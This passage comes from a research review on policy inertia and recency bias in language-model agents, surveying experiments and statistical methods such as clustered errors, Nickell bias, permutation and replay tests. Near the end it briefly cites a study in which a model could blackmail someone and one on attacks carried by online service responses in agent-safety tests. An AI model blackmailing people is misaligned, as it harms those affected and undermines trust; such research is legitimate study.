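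Diagonal attention in Qwen fell by about 11% after training. That fits the copying explanation, but training also changed the model's choices, so the lower attention could be a by-product of that change.

### Changing only the model's own words

Cutting a history removes the environment's messages along with the model's answers. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the answers. The researchers took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

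In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of each original answer. The harm therefore came from the content of the earlier answers, not their length. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one answer at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations contained at least one answer whose replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were luck, since each replacement gave a failed conversation another chance to succeed. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers also reran conversations without any edits, and the edited ones still did better.

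Errors in a model's earlier answers can make it more likely to err again. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models kept a running total, adding one number per turn from a list in the prompt. The researchers invented the earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. They scored each step against the previous total, so carrying an old error forward didn't count as a new one. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. It is unclear whether reasoning would protect an agent as well when it chooses a restriction or an order, because it can't check those choices as easily as a sum.

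Developers may often be able to leave out most of an agent's old answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in real conversations, replacing old answers with one-sentence summaries or keeping only the latest exchange often gave equally good responses with about an eighth of the text. But 36% of the users' messages made sense without any history, which is less likely with an agent's linked decisions.

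### The same search results with a different owner

An agent might also judge a result differently because the action that produced it appears to be its own. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a decision that deep-research agents make when they investigate a question online. After a search, the agent can open one of the pages or try a different search. In 245 test cases, three annotators agreed that the results were irrelevant, so the agent should search again. In another 209, at least one page was worth opening.

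Each model received every case in two forms. In one, the conversation showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the results. In the other, the same results appeared as reference material, with no sign that the model had searched for them. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, neutral | Useful results, own search | Useful results, neutral |
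|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 62 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 59 | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 25 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3-max | 26 | 41 | 98 | 97 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement on irrelevant results is roughly 15% to 30% for almost all models. In percentage points, it ranges from 14 for DeepSeek to 39 for GPT-4.1.

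Because the task and the results were the same in both forms, this design separates the effect of ownership from the effect of content. A misleading page title, for example, would mislead the model equally in each. Qwen3-max wrote the search queries in advance, so the other five models were judging searches they had never made. Their reluctance to abandon a query therefore came from a context that attributed it to them, not from private reasons for choosing it.

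The neutral form made all six models worse at recognising useful results, so part of its effect was to make them readier to search again whatever the results were. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any general leaning towards one choice. If every error was the opposite choice, d′ is about 2.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both forms, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rises from 1.6 to 2.1 with the neutral form. Ownership therefore made Claude more inclined to continue but no worse at telling good results from bad.

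The two forms also differed in format. Opening a page usually follows a search call, so a model that sees a search call in the conversation might continue the routine no matter who started it. Showing the model another agent's search call would test whether it matters that the call was the model's own. The simulated mayor falls somewhere between the two forms, since it saw its past restrictions in a report and a list of memories rather than as the model's own earlier turns.

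A third form worked better for some models. The software sent the model a separate request containing only the task, the query and the candidate pages, and asked which pages were relevant. With this form, GPT-4.1 handled 87% of the irrelevant results and 96% of the useful ones correctly. The benefit was modest in a complete research agent. Removing the filter lowered the agent's score with GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for AI assistants, from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of four questions.

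### Notes that turn one result into a rule

Many agents write notes after a task and read them before the next one. This saves space, but the model may misinterpret what happened. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to test whether such notes let chance results influence later choices.

The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of their past results. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The agent had just used the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error. One more failure would lower that tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent should use it again. A model wrote a lesson from the failed run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

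Across 11 models, sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson, the rate was 0.4%, although those sessions still had the information about the failure. With the lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time.

The standard instruction for writing lessons told the model to reflect on why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. One added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral wording after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the model chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

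| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with added note | Lesson with neutral wording | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

The neutral wording helped most models a good deal, but every failure in the experiment was temporary. An agent that learns to ignore failures might not notice when a tool has really broken.

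The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it did not. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault, so switching was less clearly a mistake. Even so, the lesson gave the session no new evidence. The same lesson had almost no effect when the session read it after a successful run, so it seems to amplify the effect of a failure the agent has just seen. The experiment can't show whether the advice matters or whether a second mention of the failure would be enough. Lucky successes misled sessions far less. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, sessions chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% without.

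A note can also lead an agent to rule out an option permanently. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose training data for scientific models. In each of 15 attempts, an agent selects half of a dataset, trains the model on it and sees the score. Without lasting notes, the agents mostly changed one thing at a time and based their next move on the latest score. With notes, they used more of their history but often drew conclusions that were too broad. One agent tried rebalancing the cell types in a dataset while filtering out uncertain examples. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853, and the agent wrote in its notes that rebalancing doesn't help. But it had tested rebalancing only with that filter, and the drop might have been chance, since each score came from a single training run.

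This error combines recency bias and policy inertia. The agent gives too much weight to one new result, and its note then preserves the conclusion. If the agent never tries rebalancing again, it never gets a result that could correct the note.

The proposed remedy is to make the agent predict each score, and give its reasons, before it sees the result. Suppose it predicts that rebalancing will add 0.01, but the score falls by 0.007. The mismatch prompts it to check which assumption was wrong, and it may record only that rebalancing failed in combination with the filter. In tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on a protein task and a cell-data task, notes alone raised the score by 0.44 and 1.71 points, respectively. Predictions alone changed it by −0.09 and +0.54, and the two together raised it by 0.98 and 3.36. Since predictions did little without notes to correct, the improvement probably didn't come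 just from extra thought before each attempt. The notes were useful on balance, even with their overbroad claims.

### When erasing memory doesn't help

Deleting old answers and notes that can mislead an agent does not always have the expected effect. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues found a case where it did not in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing.

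Four small OpenAI and Google models played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. From round 14, the software left the history unchanged, removed the opponent's defections from it, or kept only the latest three or seven rounds. Half of the agents never saw a history, so these edits didn't apply to them. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| History from round 14 | All agents | Agents that could see the history |
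|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Latest three rounds only | −4.4 | −7.0 |
| Latest seven rounds only | −7.0 | −9.2 |

Cooperation didn't recover in any version. Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the defections deepened the collapse, but cooperation fell just as much when nothing was erased. Among the agents that could see the history, it fell most in that version. The deletions had little effect or slightly slowed the decline.

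Editing the game record could have only a limited effect, for two reasons. The opponent kept defecting, so each round gave the agents new evidence, and they could learn as much about it from its latest three moves as from all the earlier ones. Some agents had also written reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the software edited the record. With the defections removed, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.8 among those that didn't. The remaining reflections may explain part of that gap, though cooperation also fell more among agents that wrote them when the history was unchanged (7.8 points against 2.9).

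The agents had learned the right response from their history. Against an opponent that always defects, defecting earns a point a round and cooperating earns nothing. If the deletion had restored cooperation, the agents would have played worse.

In other games, the content of the history made a large difference. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games over 500 rounds. Access to a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. When they replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, much of the cooperation returned. Those agents saw evidence of a friendlier past, whereas deletion left Monoli and colleagues' agents with the same hostile opponent and, in many cases, their own notes about it.

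## Testing for inertia and recency across repeated runs

A researcher who suspects inertia or recency bias in an agent usually starts with the records of finished runs. A regression on those records estimates how strongly each setting depends on the previous setting and on data of different ages. The researcher must then measure the uncertainty of these estimates and rule out correlations that appear only because everything in a run drifts slowly. These steps don't prove causation, so the researcher finishes with a replay test, changing one item of the agent's history and asking the model for the same decision many times.

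### Step 1: regress each setting on what the agent saw

For every decision, the researcher saves the setting and the whole context, and then fits

$$x_t = c + \lambda x_{t-1} + \kappa_1 d_{t-1} + \kappa_2 d_{t-2} + \kappa_3 d_{t-3} + \gamma z_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new setting and $\lambda$ is the lag coefficient. The $d$ terms are the last three figures for demand or cases, $z_t$ is everything else in the context, such as recalled weeks or the time left in the task, and $e_t$ is what the regression leaves unexplained.

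The regression should exclude anything the model writes in the same answer as its decision. For example, the simulated mayor wrote a forecast before each restriction. Last week's restriction may influence the new one partly through that forecast, so controlling for the forecast would hide some of the inertia. If the harness can show last week's record twice, the average of the recalled weeks should leave that record out, because otherwise the effect of last week's restriction would be split between two coefficients.

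Recent and recalled data have to enter together. If the regression includes only the latest figure, its coefficient becomes roughly

$$\kappa_{\text{recent}} + s \times \kappa_{\text{recalled}}$$

where $s$ is how much the recalled figure tends to rise when the latest one rises by one. In World 1, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan estimated 6.90 for last week's cases and −7.60 for recalled cases. If $s$ were 0.9, the two would almost cancel (6.90 − 6.84 = 0.06), and a mayor who responded strongly to both would seem to ignore cases. This leaves out the recalled restrictions, but it comes close to the 0.17 they found with last week's figures alone.

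When two predictors move together, including both makes each coefficient less certain, because the records contain few weeks in which only one of them changed. Adding the recalled weeks raised the standard error on last week's cases from 0.19 to 0.65, even though the regression as a whole fitted better. A correlation of about 0.96 between the predictors would cause an increase of roughly that size.

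The sum of the two coefficients is often much more precise than either one, because when one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low. The sum measures the response when both figures rise by the same amount. For the mayor it is −0.70. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of −0.95, the standard error of the sum would be only about 0.2. A researcher should calculate this standard error from the full table of variances and covariances, which regression software produces but papers rarely print.

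An old figure with a small coefficient can still influence the decision through the previous setting. In the shop that orders 15 + 0.5 × last order + 0.3 × last demand, the demand from two weeks ago isn't in the rule, but it still affects the order with a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 because it changed last week's order. To judge recency bias, the researcher should add each figure's direct and indirect effects and compare the total with the weight that the best forecaster would use.

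When an agent chooses between options rather than setting a level, the natural outcome to measure is whether it switches. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung studied a 20-step task in which an agent could wait for a reward or claim it and end the episode. They ran the task 84,540 times across eight model families and estimated, for each step, the chance that an agent still waiting would stop. The same method could estimate the chance that an agent leaves an option, given how long it has held that option and what it has just lost.

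### Step 2: treat the run as the unit

Ordinary standard errors would be fine if the regression included everything the model used, in the right form, because the only unexplained variation would then come from random sampling, which is independent across calls. In practice, a regression misses something, such as a threshold or a note in memory, and the missing influence can push many decisions in one run the same way.

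MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the damage. Each decision contributes to the error in a coefficient. The contribution is the decision's unexplained part multiplied by the part of the predictor that the other predictors don't account for. If these contributions have a correlation of $\rho$ within a run of $M$ decisions, the true variance of the coefficient is larger than the ordinary calculation gives by a factor of

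$$1 + (M-1)\rho$$

With 48 decisions and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.35, and the true standard error is 1.8 times the reported one.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding up the contributions within each run before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_g \left(\sum_t \tilde{x}_{gt}\,\hat{e}_{gt}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_g \sum_t \tilde{x}_{gt}^2\right)^2}$$

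Here $G$ is the number of runs, $\hat{e}_{gt}$ is the unexplained part of decision $t$ in run $g$, and $\tilde{x}_{gt}$ is the part of the previous setting that the other predictors don't account for. A run's total is larger when its contributions reinforce each other than when they cancel. The formula works for any pattern of dependence within runs but assumes that different runs are independent.

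With ten runs, the formula estimates a variance from only ten totals. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that no number of clusters is always safe. Twenty can be enough in favourable cases, and 200 can be too few when one or two clusters dominate the data. Runs of equal length help, but a run in which the restriction swung between 0% and 80% still influences the lag coefficient far more than one in which it hardly moved.

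Two precautions cost almost nothing. One is to use the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which for ten runs widens a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors either way. The other is to leave out each run in turn and re-estimate the coefficient. A large jump reveals a run that dominates the result, and the ten estimates also give a standard error that is usually more reliable than the one above:

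$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g \left(\hat{\lambda}_{(-g)} - \hat{\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{\lambda}_{(-g)}$ is the estimate without run $g$.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding a wild cluster bootstrap almost every time. It builds artificial data in which inertia is absent and checks how often they look as inert as the real data:

1. Fit the regression with the lag coefficient fixed at zero, and save the predicted settings and the residuals (the unexplained parts).
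2. Toss a coin for each run. On heads, keep the run's residuals. On tails, reverse the sign of every residual in the run.
3. Add these residuals to the predicted settings, fit the full regression to the result, and divide the lag coefficient by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times and compare the ratio from the real data with the artificial ones.

Reversing the signs of all the residuals in a run together preserves the dependence between its decisions. With one coin flip per run, ten runs allow 1,024 patterns, but five allow only 32, too few for a fine-grained p-value. Multiplying each run's residuals by one of six values instead allows 7,776 patterns with five runs. Because coefficients in regressions with a lagged setting are often biased, the researcher should calculate the shares of artificial ratios above and below the real one, then double the smaller share to get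 the p-value.

### One coefficient per run

A simpler method is to fit the regression to each run separately. Ten runs then give ten lag coefficients, and the dependence between decisions within a run no longer matters, because each run supplies a single number. If the agent had no inertia and each coefficient were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten would have the same sign is

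$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002$$

Nine positive coefficients out of ten give p = 0.02, and eight give p = 0.11. Five runs are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold, since even five out of five gives p = 0.06.

The sign test ignores the size of the coefficients. If their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error of the mean is $0.15/\sqrt{10} = 0.047$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.56. Much of the 0.15 standard deviation would be noise, because with 48 decisions per run and a true coefficient of 0.5, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.12 between runs.

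This method needs restrictions to vary enough within every run. If a mayor keeps the city fully open all year, the run has no lag coefficient because it doesn't show how the mayor responds to its own past restrictions. Dropping such runs after seeing the results could bias the conclusion, especially because a run that never changes might show the most inertia.

### Runs that settle at different levels

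Pooling runs that have different average levels inflates the lag coefficient. The usual remedy is to give each run its own constant, called a fixed effect, which is equivalent to subtracting the run's average from every variable. Fitting a separate regression to each run does this automatically.

Subtracting each run's average creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose the model happens to choose an unusually high setting in week 10. That raises the run's average, as do the later settings that inertia pulls up. The week 9 setting then looks lower relative to the average. Because a chance rise in one week lowers the measured setting for the week before, the regression underestimates how strongly each setting follows the previous one.

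The economist Stephen Nickell analysed this problem in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981). With a true lag coefficient of $r$ and $T$ periods per run, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{1+r}{T-1}$$

a version that *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) applies to companies followed for 24 quarters. At $r = 0.8$ and $T = 48$ it is about −0.04, so a regression on the mayor's runs would report 0.76 on average. With 20 rounds the bias is nearly −0.1, and with ten it is −0.2. More runs don't reduce it, because every run has the same bias, but longer runs do. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) derives the downward pull behind the bias and shows that it doesn't depend on the runs' levels, their starting points, the other predictors or the amount of noise.

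For runs of 48 decisions the correction is easy. Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, calculate the bias as a function of the unknown coefficient and solve for it. The same idea works with Nickell's approximation. If the estimate is $\hat{r}$, then

$$r \approx \frac{(T-1)\hat{r}+1}{T-2}$$

and an estimate of 0.76 becomes 0.80. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) compared another bias correction with a popular older method, named after Arellano and Bond, on data with 30 periods, and found that the correction gave smaller standard errors. The bias also affects regressions that predict a setting several weeks ahead from today's data, even when no past setting is among the predictors, as *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows.

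Even a corrected estimate can be too low if inertia itself made the runs settle at different levels, so it is best to report the coefficient both with and without fixed effects. A small gap means the choice hardly matters, and a large one is a reason to examine how the runs diverged. Fixed effects don't replace clustered standard errors, because they remove the dependence within a run only if the unmeasured influence shifts all of the run's decisions equally.

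### What shared random seeds do

Clustering and the sign test both assume that runs are independent. Runs that share a random seed can face the same sequence of shocks, as may have happened in the mayor study. Suppose the shared shocks produce one long wave of cases, and the mayor imposes a restriction whenever cases pass a threshold, regardless of last week's setting. If the regression doesn't account for the threshold, the lag coefficient will probably be positive in all ten runs. The sign test would then give p = 0.002, but that value assumes ten independent results, and these all come from the same wave.

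Clustering standard errors by both run and week can allow for shocks common to all runs in a given week, although MacKinnon and colleagues note that the theory behind this is still developing. No calculation can show what the agent would have done in a different epidemic.

A better design uses a different seed for each run but the same set of seeds for every version of the agent. Each version is then tested on the same ten epidemics, and the researcher can compare two versions seed by seed, which removes much of the noise. The ten differences are independent, so the sign test is valid.

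### Step 3: check for links between slowly moving series

Restrictions and case counts both change slowly, and two slow series often appear related when they aren't. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons that drifted independently of an animal's behaviour over 200 trials. An ordinary regression produced a significant link in all 1,000 simulations.

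Several common remedies did not solve the problem in the same simulations. Testing the predictions on randomly held-out time points still produced a false link every time, because each held-out point had close neighbours in the data used for fitting. Removing each series' dependence on its own previous value helped, but false positives remained too frequent. Including a lagged setting in the regression therefore protects only partially against false positives.

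Harris recommends session permutation when several runs are available. The researcher measures how well each run's data predict its settings and adds up the results across runs. The researcher then shuffles the pairings, for example by matching the settings from run 1 with the data from run 2 and the settings from run 2 with the data from run 5, and recalculates the total for each shuffle. If the correct pairing has a higher total than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the settings are related to something specific to their own run. Five runs, the minimum that Harris advises, allow 120 pairings. Ten runs allow 3.6 million, but a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

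The method fails when runs share a seed, because the epidemic rises and falls at similar times in every run. The restrictions from run 1 then fit the cases from run 2 almost as well as they fit the cases from run 1, so a mayor that followed the case count closely could fail the test. The method also requires independent runs, and runs that share a seed aren't independent.

Session permutation also can't show whether the data influenced the settings or the settings influenced the data when settings affect the data. If a mayor drew a new restriction at random every month and never looked at the case count, cases would still fall in the strict months and rise in the lax ones. The test would correctly find a link between restrictions and cases, even though the mayor hadn't responded to anything. The shop doesn't have this problem as long as the software counts the customers who leave empty-handed,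 because the order can't change how many people want the product.

Because a computer generates the demand, the shop's researcher has a better option than borrowing data from other runs. The researcher can generate thousands of new demand series by the same rule and check whether the orders fit the real series better than the new ones. This works even with one run. The Transmitter advises experimenters to "randomize everything you can", and because the researcher randomised the demand here, a positive result is evidence of cause.

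A reversal game is harder to test when the agent's own choices help trigger the next change, because a new sequence of states might contradict what the agent did. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, solve a similar problem by redrawing each random element only from values consistent with the choices and rewards recorded before and after it. They simulated a subject that couldn't see the stimulus but learned from rewards and tended to repeat its choices. The test falsely detected a response to the stimulus in 41 of 1,000 sessions, about the 5% expected by chance. When the simulated subject could see the stimulus, the test detected this in 948 sessions.

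The mayor's harness offers an easier test, because it draws five remembered weeks at random, regardless of what happened in them. If the model ignored its memories, any other draw would have led to the same restrictions. A researcher could redraw the weeks thousands of times and check whether the restrictions fit the weeks the model saw more closely than they fit the redrawn ones. That would give causal evidence about memory from the records of finished runs, without calling the model again.

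None of these methods tests inertia, because the previous setting belongs to the same series as the new one and can't come from another run. To test inertia, the researcher has to change the previous setting directly.

### Step 4: replay one decision with a different past

The researcher picks one decision from a run, saves the complete context, and makes two copies that differ only in the previous setting. For example, one copy might give last week's restriction as 20% and the other as 60%, with the same case counts in both. The researcher sends each copy to the model 50 times, in random order so that any change on the company's servers affects both equally.

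| Stated previous restriction | Calls | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 31% | 12 points |
| 60% | 50 | 47% | 12 points |

Inertia is the change in the answer divided by the change in the stated setting:

$$\frac{47-31}{60-20} = \frac{16}{40} = 0.40$$

The standard error of the 16-point difference is $12\sqrt{1/50+1/50} = 2.4$ points, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 11.3 to 20.7 points. Dividing by 40 gives an interval for inertia of about 0.28 to 0.52.

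If partial adjustment describes the agent, we can also calculate its target from these answers. A target of about 38% fits both, since 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 38.3 = 31 and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 38.3 = 47. Any two means fit some target, so a third copy is a useful check. With a stated restriction of 40%, the mean answer should be 39%. If it is 31%, the agent may be responding only to large previous settings.

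If the regression on the records gives a lag coefficient of 0.8, but replays at many points in the same runs give an average effect of 0.4, about half of the coefficient comes from something other than the previous setting's direct influence, such as slowly changing conditions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims that an agent's history caused its behavior should rest on this kind of experiment. They use a set of agent-safety tests to show that finished transcripts can mislead. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried 84.6% of the test tasks, so their high share of successful attacks is not evidence of a particular weakness.

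### Replaying single observations

To test for recency bias, the researcher changes one data point at a time. Suppose the shop's prompt lists ten weeks of demand that varies around a fixed but unknown level, so each week should get a weight of 0.10. Raising the newest figure from 75 to 105 raises the mean order by 12 units, a weight of 12/30 = 0.40. Raising the oldest figure by 30 instead raises the mean order by 1.5 units, a weight of 0.05. With 50 calls per version and a standard deviation of 12 units, each weight has a standard error of 0.08. The newest figure clearly gets too much weight, but 0.05 is too close to 0.10 to show that the oldest gets too little.

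*Bridge Evidence* (2026) instead tests search agents by removing one document from a list of ten and replaying the task from that step with an identical history. Deleting a week of demand also shortens the prompt and leaves a gap in the dates. Replacing that week's figure with an average one avoids both problems.

The newest week usually comes last in the prompt, so a model might favour it for its date or for its position. A researcher can find out which by listing the same dated weeks from newest to oldest. If the model now favours the oldest week, it was responding to position, and if it still favours the newest, it was responding to the date.

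The same method could help show whether the simulated mayor was responding to growth in cases or had become used to high case numbers. A researcher would raise the case count remembered from an old peak, leave the recent weeks unchanged, and see whether the restriction becomes milder.

### Following a change through the rest of the run

Replaying a single decision measures only the direct effect of the text. In a real run, a 60% restriction would also have lowered the case count, and the agent would have responded to that too. To measure the total effect, the researcher must go back to the week before, impose 20% in some copies of the simulation and 60% in others, and let both the epidemic and the agent continue from there.

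This requires restoring the simulation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one five times, using a fixed set of actions in place of a model. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20. This happened because the saved state didn't include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. Because copies can match one another without matching the original, researchers should also compare at least one copy with an unedited history to the run it came from.

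Even when a run is restored perfectly, the model's own randomness can change what happens next. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays failed tasks with one action changed and, as a control, with the original action, five times each using the same procedure. Without this control, a researcher could credit the change with a recovery that the agent would have made anyway. An inertia test needs the same control whenever it follows the agent beyond the edited decision.

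### Objections to edited histories

An edited history may look odd to the model. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on what the model did. Sentences the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail altogether. A changed percentage in a weekly report is less conspicuous than a sentence the model didn't write, but it might still lead a replay test to underestimate inertia.

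A researcher can avoid the problem by letting the model write both histories. Because the model's answers are sampled, the same week 11 prompt might produce 35% on one call and 50% on another, purely by chance. The researcher can build a week 12 prompt from each answer, with the same case counts, and compare the next answers. The two settings will usually differ by less than 40 points, so the test needs more calls.

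The old setting may also appear more than once, as it often did in the mayor's prompt, and an agent that keeps notes may have mentioned it in them. If the researcher changes only one copy, the prompt contradicts itself and the result is hard to interpret, so the safest approach is to search the whole context and change every copy. A further test could edit the report and the notes separately to show which matters more, as long as the researcher treats the contradictory prompts as a different condition.

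A more serious objection is that the previous setting can carry real information. Suppose cases in the simulated city were flat last week. If the restriction was 60%, each case would lead to about 1.9 more without it, compared with only about 1.2 if the restriction was 20%. To keep cases flat for another week, a sensible mayor would need to choose roughly 60% in the first scenario and 20% in the second, and would therefore score 1.0 on the replay test.

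An inertia of 0.40 is therefore not evidence of a mistake in this task. To test whether it is a mistake, the researcher can add the missing fact to both prompts, which is how fast the disease would spread without restrictions. The previous setting then provides no further information about the epidemic. The shop is a cleaner test because the last order provides no information about next week's demand when the prompt gives the distribution of that demand.

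The previous setting might also seem to reflect someone's good judgement. The prompt could remove that impression by stating that the software chose last week's restriction at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp use the term "provenance swap" for changing the source of content while keeping the content identical. They cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

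Finally, any number in a prompt might pull the answer towards it. As a control, the researcher can keep the previous restriction at 40% and put the 20 or 60 somewhere irrelevant, such as the percentage of city buses that are electric. If switching between 20 and 60 there moves the mean answer by 4 points, a quarter of the 16-point effect could be anchoring.

### How many runs, prompts and models

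The 50 calls in the example give a precise estimate of inertia at one decision in one prompt. They show little about other decisions, where the agent may behave differently. Suppose inertia varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the researcher can make 2,000 calls.

| Decisions replayed | Calls for each copy | Standard error of average inertia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
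| 20 | 50 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 |

Making a few calls on each of many decisions is clearly better than making many calls on each of a few, provided the decisions come from different runs. If several decisions come from one run, the run is again the unit of analysis, and the researcher should average their results first.

How the prompt is written matters at least as much. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and changed only the layout of the player description, from prose to a list or a table. With 30 runs per condition, this moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. An inertia score from one prompt and one model could be just as sensitive to such changes. Researchers should report each combination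 of prompt and model separately, because an average might not describe any of the models.

Comparing inertia between two models takes more runs than detecting it in one. If lag coefficients vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, ten runs are more than enough to distinguish an average of 0.45 from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models, a researcher needs about 36 runs of each.

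A reasonable plan might use 36 runs with separate seeds and replay two decisions from each run, calling the model ten times per decision for each of two stated settings. That makes 1,440 calls for one model and one wording, or 12,960 for three models and three wordings. This is affordable for a small model with short prompts, but for a large one that reasons at length, it may be better to cut calls per decision before cutting runs.

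### What to fix in advance

A researcher who tries several regressions and edits can usually find one that suggests inertia, so researchers should write down the main choices before the first run. Zhu and colleagues would first decide whether they are testing the model or the whole agent. If they are testing the model, every model needs the same prompt, memory rule and answer format. If they are testing the whole agent, each developer's harness counts as part of the product, and inertia caused by showing the last setting twice is a fault of that agent.

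The plan should also specify the predictors, the number of lags, the coefficient that decides the question, and how to treat invalid answers and runs in which the setting never changes. Decisions for the replay test should be chosen by a rule, such as weeks 12 and 30 of every run, because a researcher who browses the transcripts will be drawn to the striking ones. Plans sometimes have to change, as when Pakhomov and Nijkamp added two conditions to one experiment after seeing some results and chose the main analysis after seeing all of them. They disclose both decisions.

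The researcher also needs to decide what would count as no inertia, because a coefficient that isn't significantly different from zero may only mean that there were too few runs. The researcher could choose the smallest value that would matter in practice, say 0.1, and call inertia negligible only if the whole 95% interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With the single decision in the example, no result could meet that standard, because the interval is 0.24 wide and the range is only 0.2 wide.

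## Whether such an agent can be trusted with a series of decisions

The argument for caution rests on four claims: language-model agents show policy inertia and recency bias, these tendencies are stronger than the agents' tasks justify, they persist when an agent moves from an experiment to a real job, and ordinary scores and human review don't reveal the losses they cause. If all four are true, an agent should pass tests for these faults before it makes linked decisions alone. The last claim matters most, because if normal monitoring caught the losses, a company could use the agent and correct it when it went wrong.

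### Not every agent has both faults

The firmest evidence comes from experiments in which editing an agent's history changed its choices, as in the maze, the web searches and the chemistry experiments. The mayor's lag coefficient and the choices that followed the last payoff are consistent with those results. But the results vary considerably between agents. Some inventory agents hardly chased demand, and three recent models were never misled by a note about a chance failure.

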